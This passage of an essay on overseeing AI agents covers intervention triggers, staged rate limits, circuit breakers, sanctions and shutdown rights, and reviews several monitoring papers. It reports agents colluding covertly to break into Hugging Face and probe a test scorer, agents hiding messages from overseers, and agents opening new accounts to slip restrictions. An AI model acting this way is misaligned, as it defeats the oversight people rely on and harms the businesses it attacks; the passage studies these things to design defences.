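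In 2024, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* urged governments to support agent identifiers before agents became common. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill in the US Congress sponsored by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would address part of this. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year from enactment to publish standards, guidelines and best practices for securing agents, according to *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026). Sources differ on when the bill was introduced. Axios expected it on 3 September 2026, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, gives 9 September,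 and ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* gives 15 September. The ITPro article, which covers events up to 24 September, treats it as one of several pending bills and suggests that it could be months before any of them becomes law.

Gottheimer's office says the aim is to help businesses and federal agencies see and stop dangerous agents inside their own networks. This would mainly help each organization take inventory of its agents. It would help a retailer find an agent that an employee had set up without permission, but it would not add up orders across competing retailers.

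### Setting a trigger

Monitoring leads to intervention through a trigger, the evidence or signal that is enough to justify acting. Setting one means weighing two mistakes. Let p be the probability, on current evidence, that serious harm is coming. Let H be the cost of that harm and F the cost of an unnecessary halt. If a halt would prevent the harm, and its own cost matters only when it was unnecessary, halting is worthwhile when pH is greater than (1 − p)F, or

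p > F / (F + H).

If a mistaken halt costs $10,000 and a shortage costs $90,000, the threshold is a 0.1 probability of a shortage, so halting makes sense even though nine in ten alarms at that level would be false. A milder measure costs less when it is mistaken, so its threshold can be lower, which is one reason to slow agents before stopping them.

The formula's result also depends on who applies it. Suppose the cloud company would lose $10,000 worth of business from a mistaken halt but only $1,000 from a shortage, because other people bear the rest of the loss. Judging by its own costs, it would wait until it was about 91% sure before halting. A firm that decides for itself when to halt may therefore act too late, even if it is honest.

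If a government makes the decision, it may not disclose its evidence. When the US government ordered the suspension of Anthropic's two models in June 2026, it disclosed no specific finding about national security, according to Perez. Anthropic objected that the bypass method behind the order was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Outsiders had little basis for deciding who was right. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence for a stop. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive committed his company to the arrangement. These evaluators could examine a developer's evidence, but they would not see what 40 retailers' agents were buying.

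#### Why limits on each agent fail

Serious harm begins when the 40 agents together take more than $100,000 worth of stock in a week. To guarantee that they stay within that total, a limit set separately for each agent could not exceed $2,500 a week. This would prevent a shop from placing an ordinary $4,800 order even if the other 39 agents were idle. The limit would also have to fall whenever another retailer added an agent, and an owner could get around it by splitting one agent into several.

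A trigger on the total avoids these problems but has to allow for delay. If orders arrive at r dollars a minute and d minutes pass between crossing the trigger and stopping the orders, the trigger must be no higher than $100,000 − rd. The 40 agents ordered $192,000 worth in ten minutes, or $19,200 a minute if the orders were evenly spaced. With a delay of two minutes, the trigger must be no higher than $61,600. With a delay of five minutes, the limit falls to $4,000, which is less than one order, so any purchase would set off the trigger. A regulator who has to telephone the cloud company therefore cannot rely on this kind of trigger, even if the count is accurate.

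### Predicting violations in advance

Predicting harm before it happens would provide some of the missing time. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) presents a monitor that tries to do this for single agents. It is aimed at sequences of harmless-looking steps, such as reading a confidential file, summarising it and emailing the summary outside the company.

The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert these into one of five risk levels, from safe to violated. Dhodapkar and Pishori ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated office tasks and used most of the runs to estimate how often an agent moves from each level to the next. From these frequencies, the monitor calculates the chance of a violation within the next few steps and intervenes if it is above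 a threshold. The model treats violation as permanent because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

On 72 held-out test runs, the monitor caught 36 of the 38 that ended in a violation (94.7%), an average of 3.7 steps in advance. It also flagged four of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the violations and flagged 38.2% of the safe runs.

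These figures are less impressive given how the violations were distributed across tasks. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only six of the 157 runs in system administration and debugging did. The monitor has access to the task type. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%), which is almost exactly the monitor's score. The test therefore provides little evidence that the monitor can distinguish dangerous runs from safe ones within the same type of task.

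Another weakness, which Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge, is that their classifier's labels are based on which tool an agent used but not what it wrote, so some agents that properly removed sensitive details before sending an email may count as violators. Violations also occurred in just over half of the test runs. If they occurred in only one run in a hundred, a monitor with the same error rates would raise about 1,170 false alarms in 10,000 runs, against 95 correct ones. Dhodapkar and Pishori describe the threshold as a policy decision for whoever deploys the monitor, but it would be hard to choose one at rates like these.

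A warning of 3.7 steps might last seconds or minutes, depending on the task. That is probably long enough for software to block an action, but may not be long enough for a person to review one. More importantly for a distributed system, the experiment monitored one agent at a time, and such a monitor would flag none of the 40 purchasing agents. The method might extend to groups if someone defined the state as the share of supply already bought, but *SafetyDrift* does not test this.

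### The Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of agents acting together against their operator's intention. Initial accounts described a single system that had strayed while pursuing its test objective. Reports in August, one from OpenAI and another from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, instead described many agents. METR and Redwood Research counted more than 70,000 messages among the roughly 1,200 agents.

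The messages average about 58 per agent. That number might not look alarming in one agent's log, but these agents were supposed to have no contact, so even one exchange between two of them was a warning. Only someone looking for connections between agents would have seen it. Homeland Security Newswire concludes in *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* that testing agents one at a time can miss what they can accomplish together.

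The case is weaker evidence that monitoring single agents would have missed the attack itself. Breaking into another company's systems is recognizable as a violation from a single agent's log, unlike buying $4,800 worth of stock. OpenAI was also running research systems with reduced safeguards, so agents in ordinary commercial use may behave differently.

The agents' apparent purpose shows another difficulty with triggers. According to METR and Redwood, the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. A monitor that looked for stolen answers as a sign of cheating could have missed it.

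Attributing the attack was a separate problem from detecting it. Chocron and colleagues observe that the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask for help. OpenAI had independently noticed something odd in its own test, but the companies didn't connect the two until their investigations met. A reliable identifier on the agents' requests might have shortened the four days this took, if the requests passed through software that attached it.

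### Privacy, cost and unregistered agents

As people delegate more of their activities to agents, records of what the agents do will reveal more about those people. Chan and colleagues warn that this could make surveillance easier, because so much activity passes through a few hosting companies that a government could pressure. They mainly propose limiting who sees what. A regulator might receive only totals, or records without names, and have to show a compelling need before learning who was involved. This would work quite well for the 40 orders, because the total for a product can be calculated without names. But the suppliers would still have to share sales figures, which they may regard as commercial secrets, and someone would need to know the owners' identities to restrain one retailer and not another.

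Monitoring can also concentrate power. If banks and suppliers deal only with agents from approved companies, users may have to accept whatever prices those companies charge and whatever data they record. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting the requirements to risky services and larger businesses, and developing free software that lets people attach identifiers to agents they run themselves. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free security certificates to websites, is a precedent.

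The resources needed depend on the kind of monitoring. The *SafetyDrift* monitor takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond per step, while detailed logs need storage and people who can interpret them. False alarms may be a greater burden than either. Chan and colleagues would therefore collect more information where the risk is higher. This assumes that someone can identify the risky agents beforehand, but in the purchasing example no single agent would have stood out.

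The most serious objection is probably that dangerous agents will not register. Someone can run a freely available model on their own computer, borrow another agent's ID or make an agent imitate a person using a browser. Agents may also hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking text, which Reid and colleagues list as a way of evading oversight. The usual reply is to put the requirement on the services that agents need. A supplier could accept large orders only from identified agents and limit everyone else to $500. But the limit would also apply to shopkeepers buying by hand, and 200 unidentified $500 orders would still total $100,000.

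Unregistered agents hinder attribution much more than pattern detection when the harm passes through a point where someone can measure it. For example, an order reduces a supplier's stock by the same amount whoever places it, so a trigger based on the remaining stock works without agent IDs. An attack on a computer system has no such simple measure, so an unregistered agent may escape both pattern detection and attribution.

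## Staged intervention: rate limits, circuit breakers and graduated sanctions

A trigger determines only when to act, so a staged scheme also needs rules for what happens next. It has five parts: a measured quantity, a set of steps, a condition for moving up a step, a condition for moving back down, and a person or program that decides. The table shows an invented scheme for the 40 purchasing agents. The measured quantity is the total value of their orders, which software adds up every five minutes.

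| Step | What agents may do | Condition for moving up to this step | Condition for moving back down | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Six orders each an hour | None | None | Nobody |
| Slowed | One order each an hour | More than $90,000 worth of orders in five minutes | Attempted orders stay below $50,000 for ten minutes | Software |
| Stopped | No orders | An official confirms the danger | An official finds that someone has removed the cause | The official |

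The scheme decides when to move down a step by counting attempted orders, including those it holds back, because the restriction itself reduces spending. At the slowed step, the 40 agents can spend only about $16,000 in five minutes. If the software lifted the restriction whenever spending fell below $90,000, it would lift it after five minutes even if the agents were still trying to buy far more, and the rush would start again. The scheme has to count each order only once, because otherwise an agent that retried a blocked order every few seconds would keep all 40 agents slowed.

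### Containment and sanctions

A measure can work as containment, by reducing what agents can do, or as a sanction, by giving the agents or their owners a reason to behave. Containment, such as a block on orders, works even if nobody subject to it knows about it, while a sanction, such as the threat of a fine, does not. Many measures do both. Slowing a retailer's agents limits the immediate damage, and the lost business gives the retailer a reason to set them up more carefully.

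Containing agents requires less evidence than sanctioning them. An authority can contain agents on suspicion, because the aim is to prevent harm and the measure can be lifted if the suspicion proves wrong. To punish someone fairly, the authority has to establish who did what, which is difficult when 40 agents contribute equally. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) examines how measures against human cartels might carry over to AI, and matches each response to the strength of the evidence. A low-confidence warning leads to closer scrutiny, a medium-confidence one to an audit and perhaps restricted communication, and only a high-confidence finding to a sanction.

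This order suits punishment better than emergencies. When the evidence is weak but the danger is very large, closer scrutiny may not be enough, because the money may be gone before the evidence improves. The scheme in the table slows the agents based on the size of the rush and leaves the official to assess the reasons for it.

### Tiered circuit breakers

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose circuit breakers with several tiers for a market in which agents trade with one another. They mainly worry that a network of limited agents might together reach human-level general intelligence even if no single agent had it. Circuit breakers are one of ten design features they want in such a market. They don't expect any one feature to be enough, and hope that the features will fail for different reasons and at different times.

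Circuit breakers would respond to volatility, a rapid rise in the number of transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools at an unusual rate. The mildest steps would raise transaction costs or limit the request rate for particular fast-moving agents or for one part of the market. The strongest would pause all non-essential agent activity throughout the system. After a halt, someone would analyse the anomaly, and full operation would resume once they had classified it and, if necessary, contained it.

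The proposal is more specific about the steps than about the other four parts. But it gives no numerical thresholds and doesn't define non-essential activity. That definition would be contentious if one retailer's agents were buying medicine and another's were buying garden furniture. The proposal also sets no time limit on the analysis. A halt that lasts until someone has explained an anomaly could be long, because the behaviour of many interacting agents may be hard to explain.

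Raising transaction costs helps to separate urgent orders from the rest. Suppose the market adds a $100 fee to each order. A retailer with empty shelves would probably pay it on a $4,800 order, while one topping up a well-stocked warehouse might wait. But this works only if the agents weigh the fee, and an agent told to secure stock at any price will pay it. A rate limit doesn't depend on how the agent responds, but it holds back urgent and trivial orders alike. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a small permanent tax on interactions between agents, modelled on proposals to tax financial transactions, and acknowledge that this has risks of its own.

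The proposal assumes that the market has an operator. Agents would trade in a controlled environment with restricted connections to the outside world, and each would need a registered identity linked to its legal owner. The 40 purchasing agents buy ordinary goods from ordinary suppliers, so no market operator can raise a fee or declare a pause. Reid and colleagues propose similar tiered breakers for agents from several organisations, but place them in the shared technical layer that the organisations have agreed to use. This is closer to the retailers' situation, although the retailers have not yet made any such agreement.

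### How much the agents spend before they stop

Suppose the 40 agents misread a sales forecast and start buying many different products at full speed, again spending $19,200 a minute. If it takes 5 minutes to detect the problem and an official takes 10 more to order a halt, the agents spend 15 × $19,200 = $288,000 before they stop.

Under the scheme in the table, software cuts the rate to one sixth as soon as it detects the rush. The agents still spend $96,000 in the first 5 minutes, but only $32,000 in the next 10, for a total of $128,000. More generally, if agents spend r dollars a minute, detection takes d minutes, the human decision takes h minutes and the automatic step allows a fraction f of normal activity, the spending before a halt is

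r(d + fh).

Once the automatic cut is in place, a minute saved in detection is worth $19,200, and a minute saved in the official's decision is worth only $3,200. The cut gives the official time to think, but it does not reduce the first $96,000, which the agents spend before detection.

The result also depends on how the software applies the cut. If it gives every agent a fresh allowance of one order an hour, all 40 could use it at once and spend $192,000. The total would be $288,000 again, so the cut would have saved nothing. The software could avoid this by putting the orders in a shared queue and releasing one every 90 seconds.

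Slowing the agents helps less when the harm starts at a threshold, such as the $100,000 worth of scarce stock in the earlier example. The agents would have bought $96,000 worth by the time of detection, and at one sixth of full speed they would pass the threshold 75 seconds later. To stay within it until the official decided, they would have to slow to one forty-eighth of full speed, which is almost a halt.

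#### Making actions wait

Reid and colleagues suggest another way to gain time, a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting market action. A 15-minute delay would let the official cancel every order in the $288,000 rush, but with a 10-minute delay, $96,000 worth would take effect before the official decided. The delay would also apply to every order on ordinary days. This hardly matters for a weekly restocking order, but it might ruin an agent that trades on changing prices.

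*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) proposes a shared ledger that must approve each irreversible action before it happens. The paper compares this with two simpler controls, using fleets of 10 to 1,000 agents and a fixed amount of loss the operator will tolerate. Separate limits on each agent were safe with 10 agents, but losses reached 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. With a circuit breaker that halted the fleet once losses reached the tolerance, final losses were 1.03 times the tolerance when losses were reported immediately and 2.2 times when they were reported 50 time steps late. With the ledger, losses stayed near 0.48 times the tolerance at every fleet size.

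The breaker overshoots because it reacts only after losses have happened, the same delay that caused the $96,000 in the purchasing example. The ledger avoids this delay but seems cautious, since it left about half of the tolerance unused and may have blocked some harmless actions. It also works only if no agent can act without its approval, which an operator can arrange for its own fleet more easily than several competing retailers could.

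When a single action can cause the whole harm, slowing the agents afterwards achieves little. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, make a mathematical version of this argument in a preliminary paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). They conclude that no policy for monitoring and intervening while the agents run changes the probability of eventually suffering an irreversible systemic event. In their analysis, only measures taken beforehand, such as limiting how many agents depend on the same model, lower that probability.

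This conclusion is close to the paper's assumption that controls on a running system do not affect when an irreversible action occurs. The assumption is plausible for an agent that publishes a secret or sends one enormous payment. It does not fit the purchasing agents well, because each order is a small part of the harm and slowing the agents reduces the number of orders.

### When the alarm is false

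If the retailers wanted everything their agents were ordering, the automatic cut would hold back $160,000 of legitimate orders over ten minutes. Suppose the delay costs the retailers 2% of the value of each order, so the false alarm costs $3,200. In a real rush, the same cut prevents $160,000 of unwanted purchases. If the unwanted goods would have been worthless, the scheme breaks even at 50 false alarms for each real one. If the retailers could have resold them for 80% of the price, the cut prevents a loss of only $32,000, and the scheme breaks even at ten false alarms for each real one.

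In this example, slowing the agents is no better value than stopping them. An automatic halt would prevent $192,000 worth of unwanted purchases and cost $3,840 if the alarm was false. Both figures are 20% higher than for the cut, so the two measures break even at the same number of false alarms. The earlier argument that authorities can use milder measures on weaker evidence therefore holds only if the milder measure reduces the cost of a false alarm by a larger proportion than it reduces protection.

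A rate limit can do less harm than a halt in a false alarm if it spares the most important activity. Suppose one order in six is urgent and the others can wait ten minutes without harm. A limit that cut orders to one sixth but let the urgent ones through would then do no harm in a false alarm, while a halt would still delay the urgent orders. But every retailer has a reason to label its own orders urgent. This is a reason to include a fee among the steps, because people are more careful about calling something urgent when they have to pay for it.

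The number of false alarms depends on how many missed violations the operator will accept. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) formalizes this trade-off for controls that allow or block each step of a single agent's work. To keep the chance of an unsafe episode below δ over H steps, its method limits the chance of allowing a violation at any one step to δ/H. If the operator accepts at most a 5% chance of an unsafe episode over 100 steps, the limit is 0.05% per step.

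To choose a blocking threshold that meets this limit, the operator needs recorded examples of violations. The standard form of conformal risk control, the statistical method used here, requires at least 1,999 examples to certify a limit of 0.05%, even if the control catches every violation. With fewer examples, the operator may only be able to certify a threshold that blocks everything. An operator of a new system is unlikely to have that many examples, so requiring a strict guarantee may in effect prevent the system from running.

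Blocking everything is not always safe. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that an unnecessary restriction may leave a robot frozen mid-task.

### Lessons from stock markets

US stock exchanges have used market-wide circuit breakers since the late 1980s. Under the rules that took effect in 2013, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These two halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day at any time. Under separate rules, trading in an individual share pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. The exchanges can therefore pause one share or the whole market, and Tomašev and colleagues likewise propose both local and general steps for agents.

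The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020. An industry working group reviewed the halts in 2021 and concluded that they had worked as intended and calmed the market. The index still closed more than 7% down on three of the four days. It is hard to know how much the halts helped, since nobody can observe how those days would have gone without them.

China had a worse experience in January 2016, when its exchanges began halting trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Prices reached both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, each time hitting the second within minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the scheme after four days.

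One explanation is that traders who fear being trapped by a halt sell sooner, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described it in a theoretical model in 1994. Hui Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in another model, in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), where a breaker makes prices more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold. The events in China fit this explanation, but the market was already falling, so the size of the effect is unclear. The two Chinese thresholds were also only two percentage points apart, so a small further fall after the first halt was enough to reach the second.

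Purchasing agents could behave similarly. Suppose software will stop all orders for a product when the total reaches $100,000, and the agents know this. When the total reaches $80,000, only four more $4,800 orders will fit. All 40 agents then have a reason to order immediately, including those that would otherwise wait until the next day. Agents can react within seconds, so the effect might be stronger than among human traders, though it would depend on the agents' instructions.

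Tomašev and colleagues would withhold details of the monitoring system from the agents to keep them from gaming it. Withholding them might weaken the magnet effect but would be difficult for a regulator. Businesses usually expect to know which conduct will lead to a restriction, and their agents could work out a threshold by observing when restrictions begin. Several small steps may work better, because an agent loses less when the total crosses any one of them.

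Stock markets differ from systems of AI agents in several ways that matter for halts. Exchanges can use prices as an agreed measure of trouble, and they control the systems that carry the trades. An investor who cannot sell for 15 minutes still owns the shares afterwards, whereas an agent that stops halfway through a job may leave a customer charged for an order that was never placed. Most importantly, traders can use a halt to read the news, check their positions and raise money, while agents may learn nothing. If the agents resume with the same model, instructions and mistaken forecast, they will probably start the same rush again, so a fixed-length halt suits them less well than it suits human traders.

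### Removing abilities one at a time

A rate limit leaves an agent able to do everything it could do before, but less often. An alternative is to take away particular kinds of action. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, describe a framework with four levels of containment. Most of the authors work in risk management at Barclays, a bank, though they do not write on its behalf. The levels are:

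- Monitoring: the agent continues, but the software collects more information and a person has to approve high-risk decisions.
- Planning intervention: the agent may finish its current task but may not make new plans or change its goals until a person has reviewed it.
- Tool restriction: the agent loses access to certain tools, or receives safer versions that can read data but not change it.
- Execution isolation: the agent moves to a controlled environment where its tools return realistic but simulated results.

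Under planning intervention, a purchasing agent would complete the order it had started and then wait. Under tool restriction, it could read suppliers' catalogues but not buy from them. Under isolation, it could continue to place orders, but none would reach a supplier, and its owner could see what it would have done. Wang and colleagues prefer these steps to an abrupt shutdown because, for example, a trading agent that stops partway through a transaction may leave its bank exposed to price changes. They reserve emergency termination for critical violations that the four levels fail to contain.

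Software chooses the level of intervention by combining evidence of a violation with a score for how independently the agent works, how much it changes its behaviour and how much it retains between sessions. An agent with a higher score receives stronger containment for the same violation. When the software restricts an agent, it can also restrict its subagents, so that the agent can't easily use them to get around the measure. The conditions for returning to a lower level are less clear. Planning intervention ends with a manual review, but Wang and colleagues give no general rule for leaving the other levels.

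The test of the MI9 framework used 1,033 invented scenarios. Google's Gemini models generated the scenarios and the records of the agents' activity, and also judged the results. MI9 detected 99.81% of the violations but blocked only 57.8% of the attempts as they happened. The better of two comparison systems detected 93.98% and blocked 11.6%. The test didn't measure whether the chosen level of containment limited the damage, which is the most important question about a staged scheme.

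#### Execution gears

*Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, 2026) uses five "gears" to determine what an agent may do at a given moment, including gears for observing, suggesting, planning and executing. A purchasing agent might only be allowed to read stock levels in the observing gear, but could recommend an order to a person in the suggesting gear and place one in the executing gear. The system sends out an action only if the action's estimated usefulness is high enough, and it falls back to a safer mode when certain events occur.

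A second scale, above the gears, describes how much autonomy the agents have overall. Its four states are Stable, Meta, Assisted and Regulated. Because the two scales are separate, a supervisor can restrict a particular action without changing how the whole system is governed, and a regulator could set the overall state and let the operator choose the gears.

For a single agent, Ramaswamy and Wang prove, among other things, that actions stay within safety limits, that the system eventually settles down and that every error state has a fallback. For groups of agents, they use consensus gating, in which agents must agree before certain actions go ahead. They also use a Lyapunov analysis, which defines a measure of how far a system is from a stable condition and shows that this measure tends to fall. They conclude that the agents will never collide under the model's assumptions.

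These proofs depend heavily on their assumptions. The controller works in discrete time steps, so a danger has to develop slowly enough for the controller to respond at the next step. It can guarantee the safety only of actions that pass through it. A consensus rule needs agents that can reach one another in time and report accurately, and a Lyapunov analysis needs a reasonably good model of how the system moves. Engineers can often meet these conditions with robot arms in a fixed workspace, but the conditions are harder to meet with agents from several firms, which may have no shared controller and no reason to report accurately to one another.

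Ramaswamy and Wang tested the system on a simulated assembly cell with three agents controlling UR5 robot arms. They ran 10,000 randomised episodes and based the size of the faults on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's measurements of how robot arms lose accuracy. The system detected 99.6% of anomalies, compared with 2.1% for a single-agent baseline, and was 3.5 times as fast. Because the baseline missed almost everything, the comparison suggests that agents watching one another can notice faults that one agent misses, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the gears. Testing that would require running the same detector with and without gears and measuring the resulting damage and disruption.

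### Graduated sanctions and agents that forget

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems, found that lasting arrangements tend to have graduated sanctions, with mild penalties for first offences and heavier ones for repeated or serious offences. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) adapts this idea to groups of AI agents that maintain a shared body of knowledge. An agent that breaks the rules is first warned, then limited in how often it can submit, then stripped of privileges such as reviewing other agents' work, and finally banned. Serious violations, such as coordinated manipulation, count for more than poor content.

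The people in Ostrom's communities remember their penalties and care what their neighbours think. Many AI agents keep no memory between sessions, so an agent may not know about a warning it received the day before, and a ban has little social effect on it. Johnson therefore relies on software to enforce the penalties and lets each agent and its operator consult the agent's record. Limiting how often an agent can submit still reduces the harm it does if it doesn't remember its penalties, but the limit then works by containment rather than deterrence.

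An agent might behave differently if its program loaded the record at the start of every session. But the owner decides whether the program loads it, so the owner needs a reason to respond. At the higher steps of Johnson's scheme, the operator receives a notice and can pause the agent, repair it and put it back to work. Warning one of the 40 purchasing agents would probably achieve nothing, but warning its retailer might lead someone to correct the instructions.

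Johnson also separates broken agents from hostile ones. Random errors, such as badly formatted or duplicate submissions, suggest a malfunction, while a consistent bias suggests intent. A broken agent goes into quarantine, where its votes count for less and its work waits in a low-priority queue, but it does not move up the scale of penalties. If nobody repairs it in time, the ordinary penalties apply. The distinction is useful for owners, who should not lose their accounts over a software fault, but less useful in an emergency, because a broken purchasing agent can spend money as fast as a hostile one. A clever attacker could also imitate random errors to get the milder treatment.

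Johnson simulated the protocol with 100 agents, but the simulation did not exercise the sanctions, so there is no evidence yet that they work.

Idowu and colleagues group sanctions into three types. A penalty lowers an agent's reward or reputation score. A capability sanction removes a resource such as a tool, shared memory or a channel to other agents. A participation sanction restricts whom the agent can deal with. An agent might first be limited to a few counterparties or a probationary market, then excluded for a fixed period, and finally barred permanently. As a human precedent for exclusion, they cite the World Bank, which barred one construction firm from its projects for two years and another for four and a half.

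Some evidence suggests that penalties work on agents that are still learning. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues with simulated pricing programs, which learned by trial and error to keep prices high without any agreement. When the researchers imposed a penalty for pricing above the market average, this collusion fell sharply and approached zero as the penalty grew. The programs had many rounds to learn from the penalty. A purchasing agent built on a language model usually does not update the model after each order, so a lower score changes its behaviour only if the agent program or the owner acts on it. Capability and participation sanctions do not have this weakness because they also contain the agent.

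Penalties for the owner are more promising. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent should put down a deposit before taking on high-stakes tasks. The deposit goes to the injured party or an insurance fund if an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently. The owner then has something to lose, and the victim can receive some compensation without finding the owner. However, the arrangement depends on the overseer's judgement, and it would have difficulty judging 40 agents that each placed an order within their limits.

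#### Agents that switch accounts

Both sanctions and containment can fail if an agent returns under another name. Idowu and colleagues point out that developers can copy, reset or slightly alter an agent at almost no cost. If a platform bans "Model A", its developer might release "Model A.1" with a 1% change and a clean record. There is no agreed standard for how different an agent must be to count as a new one.

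In the purchasing example, suppose the cut to one order an hour applies to accounts, and 20 of the 40 agents open new accounts as soon as the software slows them. Those 20 continue to spend $9,600 a minute, while the other 20 spend $1,600 a minute. Over the ten minutes before the official decides, they spend $112,000, for a total of $208,000 instead of $128,000. If all 40 switch, the total is $288,000, the same as with no cut. If each agent opens two new accounts and uses both at full speed, the total rises to $480,000. The intervention would then have made things worse by driving the agents to evade the hourly limit that had been holding them back.

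Some agents might evade a restriction without intending to. An agent that has to buy stock and finds one account blocked may open another to complete its task, if its program lets it. A retailer can prevent this by denying its agents the ability to open accounts, but a regulator cannot assume that every retailer has done so.

A better defence is to tie the limit to something that agents cannot easily multiply, such as the retailer's bank balance, a supplier's remaining stock or the total value at risk. *The Irreversibility Budget* describes a test in which an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into many small ones. Separate limits on each agent let the full amount through. A shared ledger allowed only $459,000, however finely the attacker divided the transfer, because it counted the value at risk rather than the number of transactions. The same approach would work against new accounts,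 as long as their orders drew on the same budget.

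## Shutdown rights: who can stop a system and who may order it

In the staged scheme for the 40 purchasing agents, an official confirms the danger and then stops every order. The scheme takes for granted that the law lets the official do this, that somebody has to obey, and that whoever has to obey is able to stop the agents. "Kill switch" and "shutdown right" can mean any of these, so it helps to separate four things:

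- Capacity is the technical means to stop a system. The cloud company has it because it can switch off the machines.
- Power is legal permission to stop a system or to order someone else to stop it. Each retailer has it over its own agents. A regulator has it only under a statute.
- Duty is an obligation to stop a system in certain circumstances, or to keep the means of stopping it in working order.
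- An entitlement to demand a stop allows an outsider, such as a supplier whose stock is running out, to require another party to act without first persuading a regulator or a court.

A party can hold one of these without the others. LinkedIn, a networking site, used its capacity to block hiQ, a company whose software collected data from the site. hiQ then obtained a court order against the block, which an appeal court upheld twice. Perez recounts that LinkedIn prevailed only after more than five years, through its user agreement and a settlement. No court recognised a general right to shut the software out. Perez expects disputes over whether a service may block an AI agent to start from cases like this one, so a supplier that cut off the purchasing agents might have to defend its decision.

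Conversely, a regulator can have the power to order a model deleted but no easy way to check that it was. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete the face-recognition models it had developed from users' pictures without proper consent. A company can copy a model quickly, so the Commission relied on a sworn statement from Everalbum.

A right to demand a stop is rarer. One example is in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law of May 2025 on intimate images published without consent. The person in the image can ask a platform to remove it, and the platform must comply within 48 hours, even without a court order. Other laws give weaker rights. US federal law lets workers refuse a task that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them, but it leaves the emergency shutdown of a plant to qualified operators. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond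 refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. In the purchasing example, a supplier that could not halt the agents itself might have a similar right to raise an alarm, which the cloud company would have to answer within minutes.

### Perez's four dimensions

Any law on stopping a system must settle questions that Perez groups into four dimensions. The table applies these dimensions to an escalator, Perez's simplest case, and to the purchasing agents.

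| Dimension | Question | Escalator | Purchasing agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical affordances | What can someone stop, where, how fast and with what side effects? | A button stops the steps at once, usually safely | Retailers can lower limits, model providers can withdraw models, and the cloud company can switch off machines |
| Interruption authority | Who may stop it, and how can others contest the decision? | Anyone present, with a penalty for misuse | Each retailer for its own agents, and nobody for all 40 without a law or contract |
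| Epistemic triggers | What evidence is enough? | A visible accident | No agreed figure |
| Epistemic standing | Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's | Suppliers know their own stock, but nobody has to listen to them |

Triggers and standing are easy to confuse. A trigger might be that the agents have bought half of the week's supply. Standing decides whether a supplier's own count is enough to establish this or an official has to confirm it. On a railway, passengers, drivers and controllers have different kinds of standing. A passenger can raise the alarm based on ordinary observation, and the driver and controllers then judge it using their professional knowledge of the trains around them.

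Authority to stop an agent can be too narrow or too loose. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account on the system. The child can see the danger but has no permission to stop it, and there is no emergency stop button. In a documented case where authority was too loose, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut itself down. The agent did so, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. A right to stop an agent therefore needs some way to check who is exercising it, or attackers can use it.

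Even when all four questions have good answers, a stop can fail because no one uses it. In February 2026 an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, caught a man's shirt, which tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Even trained airline pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to go around and try again.

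Perez counts this reluctance among the ways a stop can fail, but none of the four dimensions quite covers it. They cover whether someone may act and on what evidence, but not whether anyone will. A company's reluctance is often commercial. The cloud company, for example, would bear only a small part of the loss from a shortage. This is a reason to impose duties as well as grant powers, since a firm can decline to use a power without losing anything.

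### What existing law requires

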